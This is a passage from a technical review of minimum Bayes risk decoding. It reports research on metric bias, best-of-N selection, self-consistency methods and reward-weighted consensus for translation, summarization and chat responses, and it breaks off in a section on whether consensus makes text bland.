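In one test sentence, an outbreak came "mit Ansage", a German idiom for something one could see coming. Beam search translated this literally, and wrongly, as "with announcement". One human translator wrote "predictably" and another wrote "on cue". The model gave the literal version more than four million times the probability of either human translation.

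Suppose that 40% of the samples contain the literal phrase, while "predictably", "on cue" and "as expected" each appear in 20%. Under a word-overlap utility, the literal phrase matches 40% of the pseudo-references at that point and each correct phrase matches 20%. If a learned metric treats the three correct phrases as equivalent, each matches 60%, and the literal phrase loses. A learned metric can count agreement in meaning even when the samples use different words, which is closer to what MBR decoding is meant to do.

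The outputs fit this account. MBR decoding with BLEU, chrF or YiSi chose translations about as probable as those from beam search, and the ones chosen with BLEU were very similar to the beam search output, scoring 77 BLEU against it. The translations chosen with BLEURT v0.2 were far less probable and scored only 40 BLEU against the beam search output. Two human translations of the same text scored 31 against each other. Against a human reference, the BLEURT output scored 25.4 BLEU and beam search scored 34.3, so by that measure the BLEURT output would have looked like a serious failure.

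MBR decoding also did better than best-of-N, which returns the sample that a reference-free scorer rates highest. In a separate evaluation, professional translators rated outputs from 0 to 6. They gave MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 an average of 4.67 and beam search 4.47. Best-of-N with two versions of COMET-QE, a scorer that reads only the source and the translation, got 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the translations it chose had nothing to do with the source sentence. Among 1,000 unfiltered samples, a few will be bad in ways the scorer doesn't detect, and choosing the highest-scoring one tends to select them. MBR decoding rarely chooses such a sample, because it rarely resembles the others. The two COMET-QE versions date from 2020 and 2021, so the result is weak evidence about best-of-N with current scorers.

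### Scoring higher than the human translation

The last column of the table shows that BLEURT v0.2 overrates the translations it is used to select. It scored them at 79.0 and the human translation at 75.6, but professional translators gave the MBR output more than four times as many error points as the human translation. BLEURT v0.2 also scored these translations higher than those selected with version 0.1, which the translators slightly preferred.

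This is metric bias. When a metric helps to select an output, its score improves more than the quality does. With a weaker model, the score can even rise while quality falls. Freitag and colleagues repeated the English-to-German experiment with a model of 93 million parameters. MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the average rating from translators fell from 4.31 to 3.55.

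Poor candidates seem to have reduced quality more than poor pseudo-references did. BLEURT was 76.2 when the large model supplied the candidates and the small one the pseudo-references, and 73.0 when the roles were reversed. It was 79.0 when the large model supplied both. The researchers did not have people rate the two mixtures.

Tuning the sampling by a metric's score can also mislead. Bertsch and colleagues cite a later experiment by Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in which epsilon sampling beat other sampling methods in both human and automatic evaluation. But people preferred a different setting from the one that scored highest on the metric.

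### Wrong years and misspelled names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to search for particular errors that metric bias lets through. They drew 100 ancestral samples for each sentence translated between English and German and used COMET to choose among them. They then looked for numbers and names that had changed.

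In one case, MBR decoding with COMET chose a translation in which a musician left a band in 1980, although the year in the source sentence was 1970. In another, it chose a translation that misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". In several cases like these, most of the samples had the correct number or name, so the error did not come from the model's distribution. The correct form was also in the source sentence, which COMET takes as input.

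They checked every number their program had flagged and counted the real errors. The share of numbers that were wrong was 4.4% with BLEU as the utility, 4.6% with chrF++, which counts shared character sequences and words, and 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET. It rose to 16.6% with a 2021 version of COMET, which was trained to predict error scores of the kind that Freitag and colleagues collected.

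Names showed a similar pattern. Amrhein and Sennrich measured how well the names of people matched those in a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. For English to German, a second human translation scored 77.7 and beam search 70.0. MBR decoding scored 62.4 with chrF++, 54.2 with the older COMET and 53.3 with the newer one. Beam search did better than MBR decoding with all three metrics on both names and numbers, so some of the loss comes from using unfiltered samples, which contain more mistakes. But MBR decoding chose from samples drawn in the same way whichever metric it used, so the gap between COMET and chrF++ comes from the metric.

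COMET can detect a wrong number. In an earlier test by other researchers, it mostly scored a correct human translation higher than a copy that differed only in having its numbers swapped. Real samples differ in many ways at once, so MBR decoding can remove a scattered error only if the utility penalizes it enough to outweigh the other differences. For example, if a wrong year lowers the average utility by 0.01 and a smoother phrase raises it by 0.03, MBR decoding will choose the smoother sentence with the wrong year, even if 90 of 100 samples have the right one.

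One can measure these penalties directly by changing one detail in a candidate, keeping the pseudo-references fixed, and checking how far the candidate's consensus score falls. Amrhein and Sennrich propose this as a general test for metrics. They also retrained COMET with synthetic examples of such errors. For English to German, this raised the score from 54.2 to 60.5 for names and from 89.1 to 90.2 for numbers. Beam search still scored higher, at 70.0 for names and 95.7 for numbers.

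### Testing metric bias on a large language model

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, to study the problem. They drew 128 samples per source segment and selected translations with many utilities. They compared the automatic scores with human error annotations of 400 segments in each of six language pairs.

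Selecting with a single metric raised scores on that metric and related ones, but people did not prefer the outputs to those from greedy decoding. The usual precaution of selecting with one learned metric and evaluating with another is therefore not enough. Learned metrics often start from similar pretrained networks and are trained on the same collections of human ratings, so they are likely to share some mistakes.

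Part of this is a statistical effect of picking a maximum. A metric's score for a candidate is m = q + e, where q is the candidate's real quality and e is the metric's error. The top candidate usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the metric overrates it. If q and e are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest m among 128 samples will average about 3.7, half from quality and half from error.

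Greedy output is usually better than a typical sample, so this example sets its quality at 2 and the metric's error on it at 0. The metric shows a gain of 1.7 over greedy decoding, although the selected translation's quality is 0.2 lower. A second metric, whose errors correlate at 0.25 with the first metric's, scores the selected translation 2.3 and also shows a gain. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern Kovacs and colleagues observed, with higher scores on the metric used for selection, smaller gains on related metrics and no benefit for the reader.

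### Selecting with several metrics

One possible remedy is to select by the average of several metrics, so that some of their errors cancel out. In the same calculation, using four metrics with errors of the same size and a correlation of 0.25 between any two raises the real quality of the selected translation from 1.8 to about 2.2, which is better than greedy decoding.

Kovacs and colleagues combined metrics by averaging ranks. Each metric ranks all the candidates, and the candidate with the best average rank wins. A translation that ranks 1st, 40th and 55th under three metrics has an average rank of 32 and loses to one that ranks 6th, 8th and 10th, which has an average rank of 8. Because metrics use different scales, averaging their raw scores would let a metric with widely spread scores dominate. Ranks prevent this and also limit how much one metric's extreme score can help a candidate.

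Choosing translations by their average rank across several metrics beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation, so it is the best-supported way to use MBR decoding for translation with a large language model. That support comes from only one model and one set of annotations. The method helps less when all the metrics give too small a penalty to the same error, such as a wrong year, because averaging their ranks does not correct a weakness they share.

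Combining metrics also makes automatic evaluation harder, because a metric used for selection can no longer serve as an independent check, and the remaining metrics are usually related to it. A developer who selects with most of the good metrics needs people to judge whether the result has improved. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) aims to reduce overfitting to the utility by separating a table of numbers into its main patterns.

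### Why did the two human evaluations disagree?

Freitag worked on both studies, but their designs differed widely. The earlier study compared MBR decoding with beam search on a dedicated translation model, in both directions between English and German, using 1,000 unfiltered samples and BLEURT. The later study compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding on a general-purpose model, in six language pairs, using 128 samples and many metrics. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't be certain which of them mattered.

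The baseline is a likely reason, because beam search with the 2021 model made many errors of the kind that MBR decoding corrects, such as literal translations of idioms. Terminology accounted for 53 of the 96 major errors that disappeared in the four categories listed above. A large language model is trained on far more text and probably makes fewer of these errors under greedy decoding. The 2021 results support this, since the only significant improvement was in the translation direction where beam search had an error score of 2.030, not in the one where it had 0.345.

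However, MBR decoding does not always improve a poor baseline. The 93-million-parameter model had the lowest-rated beam search output, and MBR decoding made it worse. The method seems to work only when a model's samples are good enough to represent human translations but its default output is still much worse than its best samples.

For recent models, samples may also differ so little in quality that a metric's choice among them mostly reflects the metric's own errors. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, translated Finnish into English with two Gemma 3 models and two Qwen 3 models at their default settings. On COMET, which here runs roughly from 0 to 1, a single random sample scored within 0.002 of beam search for all four models. In the 2020 experiments by Eikema and Aziz, a single unadjusted sample was much worse than the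 beam search output. A random sample is now close to the standard output because the models are much better and their default settings sharpen the distribution.

In both evaluations, learned metrics overrated the translations that learned metrics had selected. The improvement was still large enough for human judges to find in 2021, but not in 2024.

### Summaries

A summary leaves more room for choice than a translation, because writers can differ about what to include as well as how to say it. Consensus might therefore be more useful for summaries, since it favors points that most samples include. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) applied MBR decoding to summaries with BERTScore as the utility, and called the method "crowd sampling".

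Bertsch and colleagues tested MBR decoding on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with BART-Large, a summarization model. They used 30 pseudo-references and 30 separate candidates. ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of single words with a human summary, was 43.98 for greedy decoding and 43.16 for beam search with width 5. MBR decoding scored 46.89 with ROUGE-1 as the utility and 46.04 with BERTScore as the utility.

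Scores also rose on metrics that weren't used to select the summaries. With ROUGE-1 as the utility, overlap in pairs of words rose from 20.88 to 22.29, and BERTScore rose from 88.04 to 88.41. Even selecting with BEER, a metric designed for translation, gave a ROUGE-1 of 46.31. But all these metrics measure resemblance to the same human summary, so they are related closely enough for metric bias to be a concern. Bertsch and her co-authors used no human judges.

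In an earlier experiment by other researchers, with the same model and articles, MBR decoding with BEER did worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues attribute the difference to the candidates. The earlier researchers reused their ancestral samples as candidates and added some outputs from other decoding methods, whereas in the later experiment the candidates were drawn separately at a low temperature. Candidate quality also mattered in the translation experiments.

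Beam search usually needs a correction for length, so Bertsch and colleagues tried giving longer pseudo-references more weight in MBR decoding. With 50 samples of each kind, dividing by length lowered ROUGE-1 from 47.70 to 44.29. Uncorrected MBR summaries were 112% as long as the human ones, compared with 114% for length-corrected beam search. MBR decoding's gain over beam search was much smaller on a Romanian-to-English translation test than on summaries. With no length correction for either method, MBR decoding with BLEU scored 33.56 BLEU and beam search 33.21, and MBR decoding was also marginally ahead on chrF and BLEURT.

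#### Checking summaries against the article

Word overlap says little about whether a summary is true. A consensus score does not fill that gap, because pseudo-references can share an invented detail. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, therefore combine consensus with a check against the source. Their system, ConSUM, works as follows:

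1. Sample 16 candidate summaries and 64 pseudo-references.
2. Compute each candidate's consensus score with MENLI, a metric that uses a neural network to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another.
3. Score each candidate against the article with FENICE or FIZZ, two reference-free scorers for factual consistency.
4. Put both scores on a common scale and return the candidate with the highest weighted average, with 75% of the weight on consensus.

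The researchers tested it on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and on XSum, whose summaries are one sentence long and more often contain invented details. The table shows two measures of factuality for summaries of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, averaged over three older summarization models. MENLI here compares the output with a human summary, and FIZZ compares it with the article. Higher scores are better on both.

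| Selection | MENLI entailment | FIZZ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 39.4 |
| Source check only (FENICE) | 6.0 | 55.8 |
| Source check and consensus | 10.4 | 52.4 |
| Consensus only (MENLI) | 11.3 | 47.3 |

All three kinds of selection improved both measures, which metric bias alone would not easily explain. But their ranking depends on the measure. Selection by consensus with MENLI scores best on MENLI, and selection by a source check scores best on FIZZ, a different source check. Combining the two comes second on both. On XSum, the combination raised FIZZ from 16.9 to 27.8 and MENLI from −31.2 to −20.4.

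The source of the candidates mattered again. When they came from a form of beam search that produces varied outputs, FIZZ fell from 68.4 to 60.6 with consensus alone and to 65.9 with the combination. These candidates were much more faithful to the article to begin with, so choosing a popular but less accurate summary could lower the score more.

The 75% weight was also a compromise. With FENICE as the source check, using a weight of 75% gave the same average score over several rescaled metrics as using no consensus on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. On XSum, the combination scored 78, compared with 35 for the source check alone and 40 for consensus alone. The averages include MENLI and FENICE, the two metrics used to select summaries, so they favor combining the two.

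Human raters preferred ConSUM's summaries to those from other systems. This is the main human evidence for consensus in summarization, but ConSUM combines consensus with a source check. The result therefore doesn't show how consensus would perform without the check, and the FIZZ results give some reason to doubt that it would perform well.

### Building a consensus answer

All these methods return one of the samples. If three summaries each leave out a different important fact, even the best of them is incomplete. Tomov and colleagues avoid this limit by turning each output into a structure whose parts they can combine.

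For summaries, the structure is a list of relations that a language model extracts from the text, such as "Paris is the capital of France". The distance between two lists is the number of relations that appear in only one of them. If a relation appears in a share p of the samples, leaving it out adds p to the average distance and including it adds 1 − p. The best list therefore contains the relations that appear in more than half of the samples, and those that appear in exactly half can be included or left out.

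If three summaries contain the relations {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, each relation appears in two of the three, so the consensus list is {a, b, c}. Its distance from each summary is 1, for a total of 3. Choosing any one of the three summaries instead would give distances of 0, 2 and 2, for a total of 4, so the constructed list is closer to the samples overall.

With 20 samples per article, the constructed lists were closer to the human summaries than the lists from any selected sample. For the smaller Gemma model, the average distance was 2.18 for beam search, 1.93 for the best single sample under MBR decoding and 1.60 for the constructed list. The researchers also turned the constructed lists back into text and scored it with AlignScore, a learned metric for factual consistency. All four models scored higher with this text than with beam search, at 0.86 to 0.89 compared with 0.83 to 0.85.

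For every model, greedy decoding or another standard method scored higher than the constructed list on F1, which balances missing relations against wrong ones. The method leaves out doubtful relations because including one is more likely to increase the distance than to reduce it. This makes the summary more reliable, but it may say less. In the extreme case, the consensus is the empty set. For example, if a model is asked which oceans border the United States and its three samples are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian", no answer has a majority. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a useful way for a system to decline to answer, though it would be a poor result for someone who wanted a summary.

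In tests on questions with several correct answers, the method's advantage over others grew as the model's responses became more varied. When the responses agreed, all the methods gave much the same answer.

Translation has no comparable list of parts. Tomov and colleagues represented each translation as a vector of length 1, averaged the vectors and rescaled the average to length 1. The result is the point with the smallest average cosine distance, a measure of the angle between vectors, to all the samples. A vector is not readable text, so they computed COMET on the sampled translation nearest to that point. It scored about the same as beam search for all four models. All of these results come from automatic measures, and the researchers recommend the method mainly for tasks where the structure is more useful than the text.

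### From sentences to documents

The translators in the 2021 evaluation could see the whole document, but MBR decoding had chosen each sentence separately, which can make a text inconsistent. If a German word has two good English translations, one may have the higher consensus score in the first sentence and the other in the second, so the text uses two names for the same object.

Treating a whole document as one candidate would keep its terms consistent, but learned metrics accept only a limited number of tokens, as Kovacs and colleagues point out. The versions of COMET that Amrhein and Sennrich used rely on a network limited to about 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, per text. A longer document would have to be truncated or scored in pieces.

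Choosing among whole documents also makes it harder to find a good candidate, because good and bad sentences largely cancel out within each document and the program can't select them separately. Suppose a document has 20 sentences and the quality of each varies independently from sample to sample. The average quality of a document then varies only 1/√20 as much as the quality of a single sentence. Picking the best of 100 documents would therefore raise the average quality per sentence less than a quarter as much as picking the best of 100 versions of each sentence.

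## Does it work for instructions and conversation?

MBR decoding improves answers to open-ended instructions when a language model compares the candidates. Comparing them by word overlap helps only a little, and comparing them with some embedding models gives worse answers than greedy decoding. Most of the evidence comes from Llama models released in 2023 and 2024, with other language models grading the answers.

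### A language model as the utility

Two good answers to a request for travel advice may share few words and recommend different places. COMET and similar metrics are of little use here because they were trained on ratings of translations. A language model can rate almost any kind of answer, so *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) uses language models as utilities.

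Their main judge was Prometheus-2-7B, a small model fine-tuned to grade text. It reads the instruction, a scoring guide, a candidate and a reference, then writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 5. For each prompt, the researchers drew 30 candidates at a temperature of 0.3 and had Prometheus grade each one against the others. For best-of-N, they used the same judge without a reference. So MBR decoding took about 900 gradings per prompt, compared with 30 for best-of-N.

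The experiments used five chat models: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 single prompts, and its score is the percentage of answers that a judge prefers to GPT-4's, corrected for length. MT-Bench has 80 conversations of two turns each, which a judge rates from 1 to 10. GPT-4o was the judge for both. The table shows the change from greedy decoding, averaged over the five models.

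| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with SFR-Embedder | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Beam search, width 10 | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| Longest candidate | −3.5 | −0.04 |

MBR decoding with Prometheus scored highest of these methods for every model on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval it gained between 3.3 and 4.4 points per model. This raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 to 23.4%, above the 22.8% that the 70-billion-parameter version scored with greedy decoding. On MT-Bench the stronger models gained less, with increases of 0.38 for the smallest Llama-2 and 0.15 and 0.21 for the two Llama-3 models. The chosen answers were somewhat longer than greedy ones, but length alone can't explain the gain, since picking the longest candidate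 lowered the scores.

Much of the gain from ROUGE and BERTScore may come from the sampling settings. In a further test on two of the Llama-2 models, MBR decoding with ROUGE-1 gained 1.9 points on AlpacaEval, while a single answer drawn by nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 gained up to 1.5 points without any selection. MBR decoding with Prometheus gained 3.4 points on the same two models, which is harder to attribute to the sampling settings.

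SFR-Embedder turns each text into a vector, and the utility is the similarity between two vectors. Wu and colleagues suspect that such models learn to separate topics but miss the finer differences between 30 answers to one question. The result also depends on the embedding model. On the two Llama-2 models, one alternative lost 0.5 points and another gained 1.6.

### Which requests benefit

MBR decoding with Prometheus improved answers to most types of AlpacaEval question. The gains were largest in technical writing, recommendations and creative writing, and smaller in coding and mathematical reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning questions produce fewer good candidate answers, and that the judge may be unable to recognize them. The breakdown is rough because only 26 questions, about 3%, were mathematical and about 54 were on coding.

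Consensus helps most with creative writing, which is perhaps surprising because that is where answers can differ most. But the judge used the other answer as a reference for grading helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, not similarity as such, so a candidate can score highly against a reference it hardly resembles.

For the largest Llama-2 model, Wu and colleagues also varied the number of candidates and the temperature. The win rate stopped rising at about 20 candidates. It rose with temperature at first but dropped quickly above 1.0. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.3, so they may understate what the method can do.

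### How far to trust the gain

Prometheus's scores correlate strongly with GPT-4's, and GPT-4o graded the results, so metric bias could explain part of the improvement. Wu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the consensus scores on candidates from the smaller Llama-3 model. It was only 0.12 with Prometheus as the judge and at most 0.14 with any judge. They take this as a sign that the judges were not overly biased toward GPT-4o.

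But selecting from a large sample can raise GPT-4o's score even when the correlation is weak. If both scores are normally distributed, the best of 30 candidates by consensus score is about two standard deviations above average on that score. With a correlation of 0.12, it will be about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on GPT-4o's score. That gain could reflect better quality or a preference the two judges share. Best-of-N with Prometheus could benefit from the same preference but gained only half as much, so a shared preference is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two methods.

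In a small human study reported in the paper's appendix, four volunteers compared answers from the largest Llama-2 model, with 60 comparisons for each pair of methods. They preferred MBR decoding to greedy decoding in 30% of comparisons, preferred greedy decoding in 16.7%, and called the rest a draw. When the choice was between best-of-N and greedy decoding, they preferred best-of-N in 21.7% and greedy decoding in 18.3%.

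MBR decoding won 18 comparisons and lost 10. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. Wu and colleagues say the study rules out the possibility that their judge selected answers that score well but are worse. The results support this claim, but 28 decided comparisons are too few to confirm it.

The newest chat models in the paper are two Llama-3.1 models from 2024. MBR decoding with Prometheus raised their AlpacaEval scores from 34.2% to 40.2% and from 42.1% to 45.8%, so the gain had not faded by then. Wu and colleagues expect that a small judge will stop being useful for very strong models and complex tasks, but they did not find where that happens. Their benchmarks also don't cover conversations of more than two turns.

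### Why comparison beats direct scoring

On MT-Bench, MBR decoding beat best-of-N with each of six judges on each of the five original Llama models. With the larger Llama-3 model as the judge, MBR improved on greedy decoding by an average of 0.41, and best-of-N by 0.06. One explanation Wu and colleagues offer is that language models grade more accurately when they have a reference, as several earlier studies found. The other is that averaging many grades smooths out the judge's mistakes, whereas best-of-N relies on a single grade per candidate.

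The coarse scale may also matter. If Prometheus grades 30 candidates once each from 1 to 5, at least six must share a score, and best-of-N may choose arbitrarily among several that tie for first. Averaging 30 grades for each candidate can separate one with 4.2 from one with 3.9.

Wu and colleagues leave it to future work to decide between their explanations, but two experiments would help. One would test smoothing alone by averaging 30 grades for each candidate, given without a reference and with some randomness in the judge's output. The other would test the effect of a reference alone by grading every candidate once against the same sample.

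Even then, the answer might not be clear. Grading an answer repeatedly cannot correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as overrating confident answers, but changing the reference might. References can also mislead the judge. The prompt for the Llama-3 judges describes the reference as the best possible answer from a human expert, although it is another sample. If it contains an error, the judge may mark a correct candidate down for disagreeing with it.

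Best-of-N does much better with a suitable scorer. Starling-RM-7B is a reward model, a network that rates an answer's quality with a single number, and it can't use a reference. With it, best-of-N gained 0.34 points on MT-Bench, slightly more than the 0.28 for MBR decoding with Prometheus, and needed 30 scores per prompt instead of about 900. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Starling's finer scale and its strength on chat. MBR decoding still gained more with each of the two best judges, at 0.39 and 0.41 points. Whether MBR decoding beats best-of-N therefore depends on which scorers are available.

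### Asking for the most consistent answer

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the many comparisons with a single prompt. The model is given all the sampled answers and picks the most consistent one, using its own criterion for agreement. In one example, the answers were lists of names and no two matched, but the model picked the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

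With eight samples, Universal Self-Consistency worked about as well as voting on tasks where voting is possible. On grade-school mathematics, PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with Universal Self-Consistency, 90.4% with an ordinary majority vote and 85.7% with greedy decoding. On writing database queries, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 45.5% with Universal Self-Consistency and 45.6% with a vote based on the results of running the queries.

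It also helped with free-form answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, the share of answers that a fine-tuned GPT-3 model judged truthful rose from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for gpt-3.5-turbo.

The method has trouble with large samples. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell when Chen and colleagues increased the number of answers from 8 to 16. They attribute the drop to long prompts and the model's imperfect counting. Shuffling the answers made little difference. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) gives an example of another weakness, in which a model checked several solutions to a mathematics problem step by step but went straight to a conclusion when given programs.

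Consistency may also be the wrong criterion. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on government reports and from 31.7 to 33.0 on television transcripts. A summary can score higher on ROUGE-1 simply by covering more, though, and nobody checked whether readers preferred the detailed ones.

Wu and colleagues compared Universal Self-Consistency with MBR decoding on the two Llama-3.1 models, whose prompts can hold all 30 answers. Universal Self-Consistency raised the AlpacaEval scores by 3.1 and 1.6 points, while MBR decoding with Prometheus, a specialized judge, raised them by 6.0 and 3.7. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the Llama models selected their own answers for Universal Self-Consistency, while MBR decoding relied on Prometheus.

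### Agreement among embeddings

An embedding model can compare many more answers than fit into one prompt. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, turn each answer into a vector and group the vectors into clusters. They then choose the answer nearest to the centroid, or average vector, of the largest cluster.

They also tried skipping the clusters and returning the answer nearest to the centroid of the whole sample. This is MBR decoding under another name. If every vector eᵢ has length 1 and c is the average of all n vectors, the consensus score of answer i under cosine similarity is:

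(1/n) × Σ eᵢ · eⱼ = eᵢ · c

The squared distance from eᵢ to c is 1 + |c|² − 2(eᵢ · c), so the answer nearest to c has the highest consensus score.

The table shows the accuracy of both methods with 256 samples on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The embeddings covered the whole solution, not just the final answer.

| Answer returned | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.8% | 84.5% |
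| Nearest to the overall centroid | 63.9% | 85.3% |
| Nearest to the largest cluster's centroid | 63.9% | 89.9% |
| Farthest from the overall centroid | 30.0% | 74.7% |

Answers far from the center were much worse than average for both models, as expected if errors are scattered. Ontalvilla and colleagues call the two centroid methods nearly equivalent, which is true for Llama, but the cluster method was 4.5 points better for Qwen. This is possibly because an overall average can fall between groups of answers, which matters more when a question has several valid answers.

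Voting on the final answer, where possible, worked better than either method, reaching 71.9% for Llama with 256 samples and 91.2% for Qwen with 128. Embeddings of whole solutions reflect the wording and order of the reasoning, so two solutions with the same result can have embeddings that are far apart. Embedding only the final answers raised Llama's score from 63.9% to 69.2%.

On tasks where a simple vote can't choose the answer, the results were mixed. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the cluster method raised accuracy from 66.0% to 70.1% for Llama and from 83.5% to 88.1% for Qwen. On news summaries, it raised scores by less than one ROUGE-1 point for these two models and didn't improve them for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

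Universal Self-Consistency was often better than clustering with four or eight samples. On HumanEval with Llama, it scored 70.0% with eight samples, compared with 68.7% for clustering, but fell to 67.5% with 128. On news summaries, it did worse than random choice at every sample size tested. This conflicts with the gains Chen and colleagues found on summaries, perhaps because the models used for selection here were small.

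These models are newer than most of those Wu and colleagues tested, but the tasks do not include dialogue, which Ontalvilla and colleagues list as a gap. Good results on mathematics may not carry over to dialogue. SFR-Embedder's failure on AlpacaEval suggests that closeness between embeddings is a weaker sign of quality when nearly all the answers are on topic and none is plainly wrong.

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) proposes training embeddings specifically for comparing answers. The method appends a few learned tokens to each answer and compares the vectors the model computes for those tokens.

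### Combining consensus with a reward model

Choosing by consensus keeps errors that the samples share, while best-of-N tends to pick answers that the reward model overrates. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues observed this overrating with reward models trained on few examples (*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, 2024). As the number of samples rose beyond 32, the answers that best-of-N selected scored lower on a better reward model.

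Their remedy is to choose the answer y that maximizes the reward plus a multiple of the consensus score:

R(x, y) + β × (1/N) × Σ u(y, yⱼ)

The combined rule is best-of-N when β = 0 and MBR decoding when β is very large. Suppose one answer has a reward of 2.0 and a consensus score of 0.3, and another has 1.8 and 0.7. Best-of-N picks the first. With β = 1 the totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the combined rule picks the second.

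Developers who train a model on rewards usually limit such errors by penalizing its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. For a single chosen answer, that penalty is −log P(y | x), so it favors the most probable text, with all its problems. Jinnai and colleagues found that adding this penalty to best-of-N hardly improved the results.

The consensus score penalizes a different kind of distance, the Wasserstein distance. If a system always gives the answer y, the only way to turn its distribution into that of the samples is to move an equal share of probability from y to each sample. The Wasserstein distance is therefore the average dissimilarity between y and the samples, which is lowest for the answer with the highest consensus score.

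The researchers tested the combination on instructions and on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using up to 128 answers from a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used three weaker reward models to select answers and a stronger one, Eurus, to grade them. The weaker models' rankings of the answers correlated with those of Eurus at 0.32 to 0.40. The combination scored higher than both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings.

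That comparison favors the combination, because the researchers tuned β on separate prompts using Eurus's own scores, and best-of-N has no such setting. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the reward model and the data, although about ten prompts were enough to find a good value. When the selecting and grading models agreed closely, adding consensus brought little or no benefit. The researchers did no human evaluation.

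Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, use the reward to decide how much each pseudo-reference counts. They start from the distribution that gets the highest expected reward, minus β times its divergence from the original model. This distribution is proportional to P(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β). Sampling from it directly is infeasible, so they sample from the model and give each pseudo-reference a weight:

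wⱼ = exp(R(x, yⱼ)/β) / Σ exp(R(x, yₖ)/β), summed over all samples k

The output is the candidate with the highest Σ wⱼ × u(y, yⱼ). A large β makes the weights equal and gives ordinary MBR decoding. A very small β puts all the weight on the sample with the highest reward, which gives best-of-N.

These weights can correct an error that most samples share. In the earlier example of an idiom, the seven wrong translations each scored 0.78 and the three right ones 0.62. If a reward model gives the right translations 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.7, and β is 0.1, each right translation counts about 7.4 times as much as a wrong one. The three right translations then have 76% of the weight, and the scores become 0.80 for a right translation and 0.60 for a wrong one. If the reward model is wrong, the weights can favor a bad sample in the same way. Among ten samples, one with a reward of 1.0 would have 69%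 of the weight if the other nine had 0.7.

Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and programming with Qwen-2.5-math, Granite 3.3 and Phi-4 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The reward models scored each step of a solution. The stronger existing method was sometimes best-of-N and sometimes a vote weighted directly by reward. The new method mostly matched or beat the stronger of the two, so developers have less need to know in advance which one to use.

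The rewards can also determine how many samples to draw. The program adds up exp((R − 1)/β) over the samples, where 1 is the highest possible reward, and stops when the total reaches a target. For the larger Qwen model and its matching reward model, with a target of one, a single sample was enough for all but the hardest 15% of problems. When the researchers used a reward model trained on mathematics to score code, its scores were very low, so the program drew far too many samples regardless of the problem's difficulty.

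## Does choosing the consensus make the text bland?

Choosing the consensus can make a single answer worse when good answers fall into distinct kinds, because a mixture of two kinds can have a higher consensus score than the best example of either. The evidence that MBR decoding makes a model's texts duller in general is much weaker. Simple word counts show almost no loss of variety, and human evaluations have measured errors or overall preference, which reveal little about blandness.

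Poor compromises and a lack of variety can occur separately. A travel plan that is half beach holiday and half mountain hike is a poor compromise even if nobody has ever written one like it. A system that recommends the same excellent beach holiday to everyone avoids compromises, but its recommendations have no variety.

### How a rare mixture can win

Suppose a model produces ten samples: four of kind A, four of kind B and two of kind C, which mixes A and B. Two texts of the same kind have a similarity of 1, an A and a B have a similarity of 0.1, and a C has a similarity of 0.6 to either. The consensus scores are:

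- A: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.56
- B: the same, 0.56
- C: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

MBR decoding returns C, the rarest kind. It would return C even if C appeared only once in a very large sample and the rest were split evenly between A and B, because A and B would each score about (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and C would score about 0.6.

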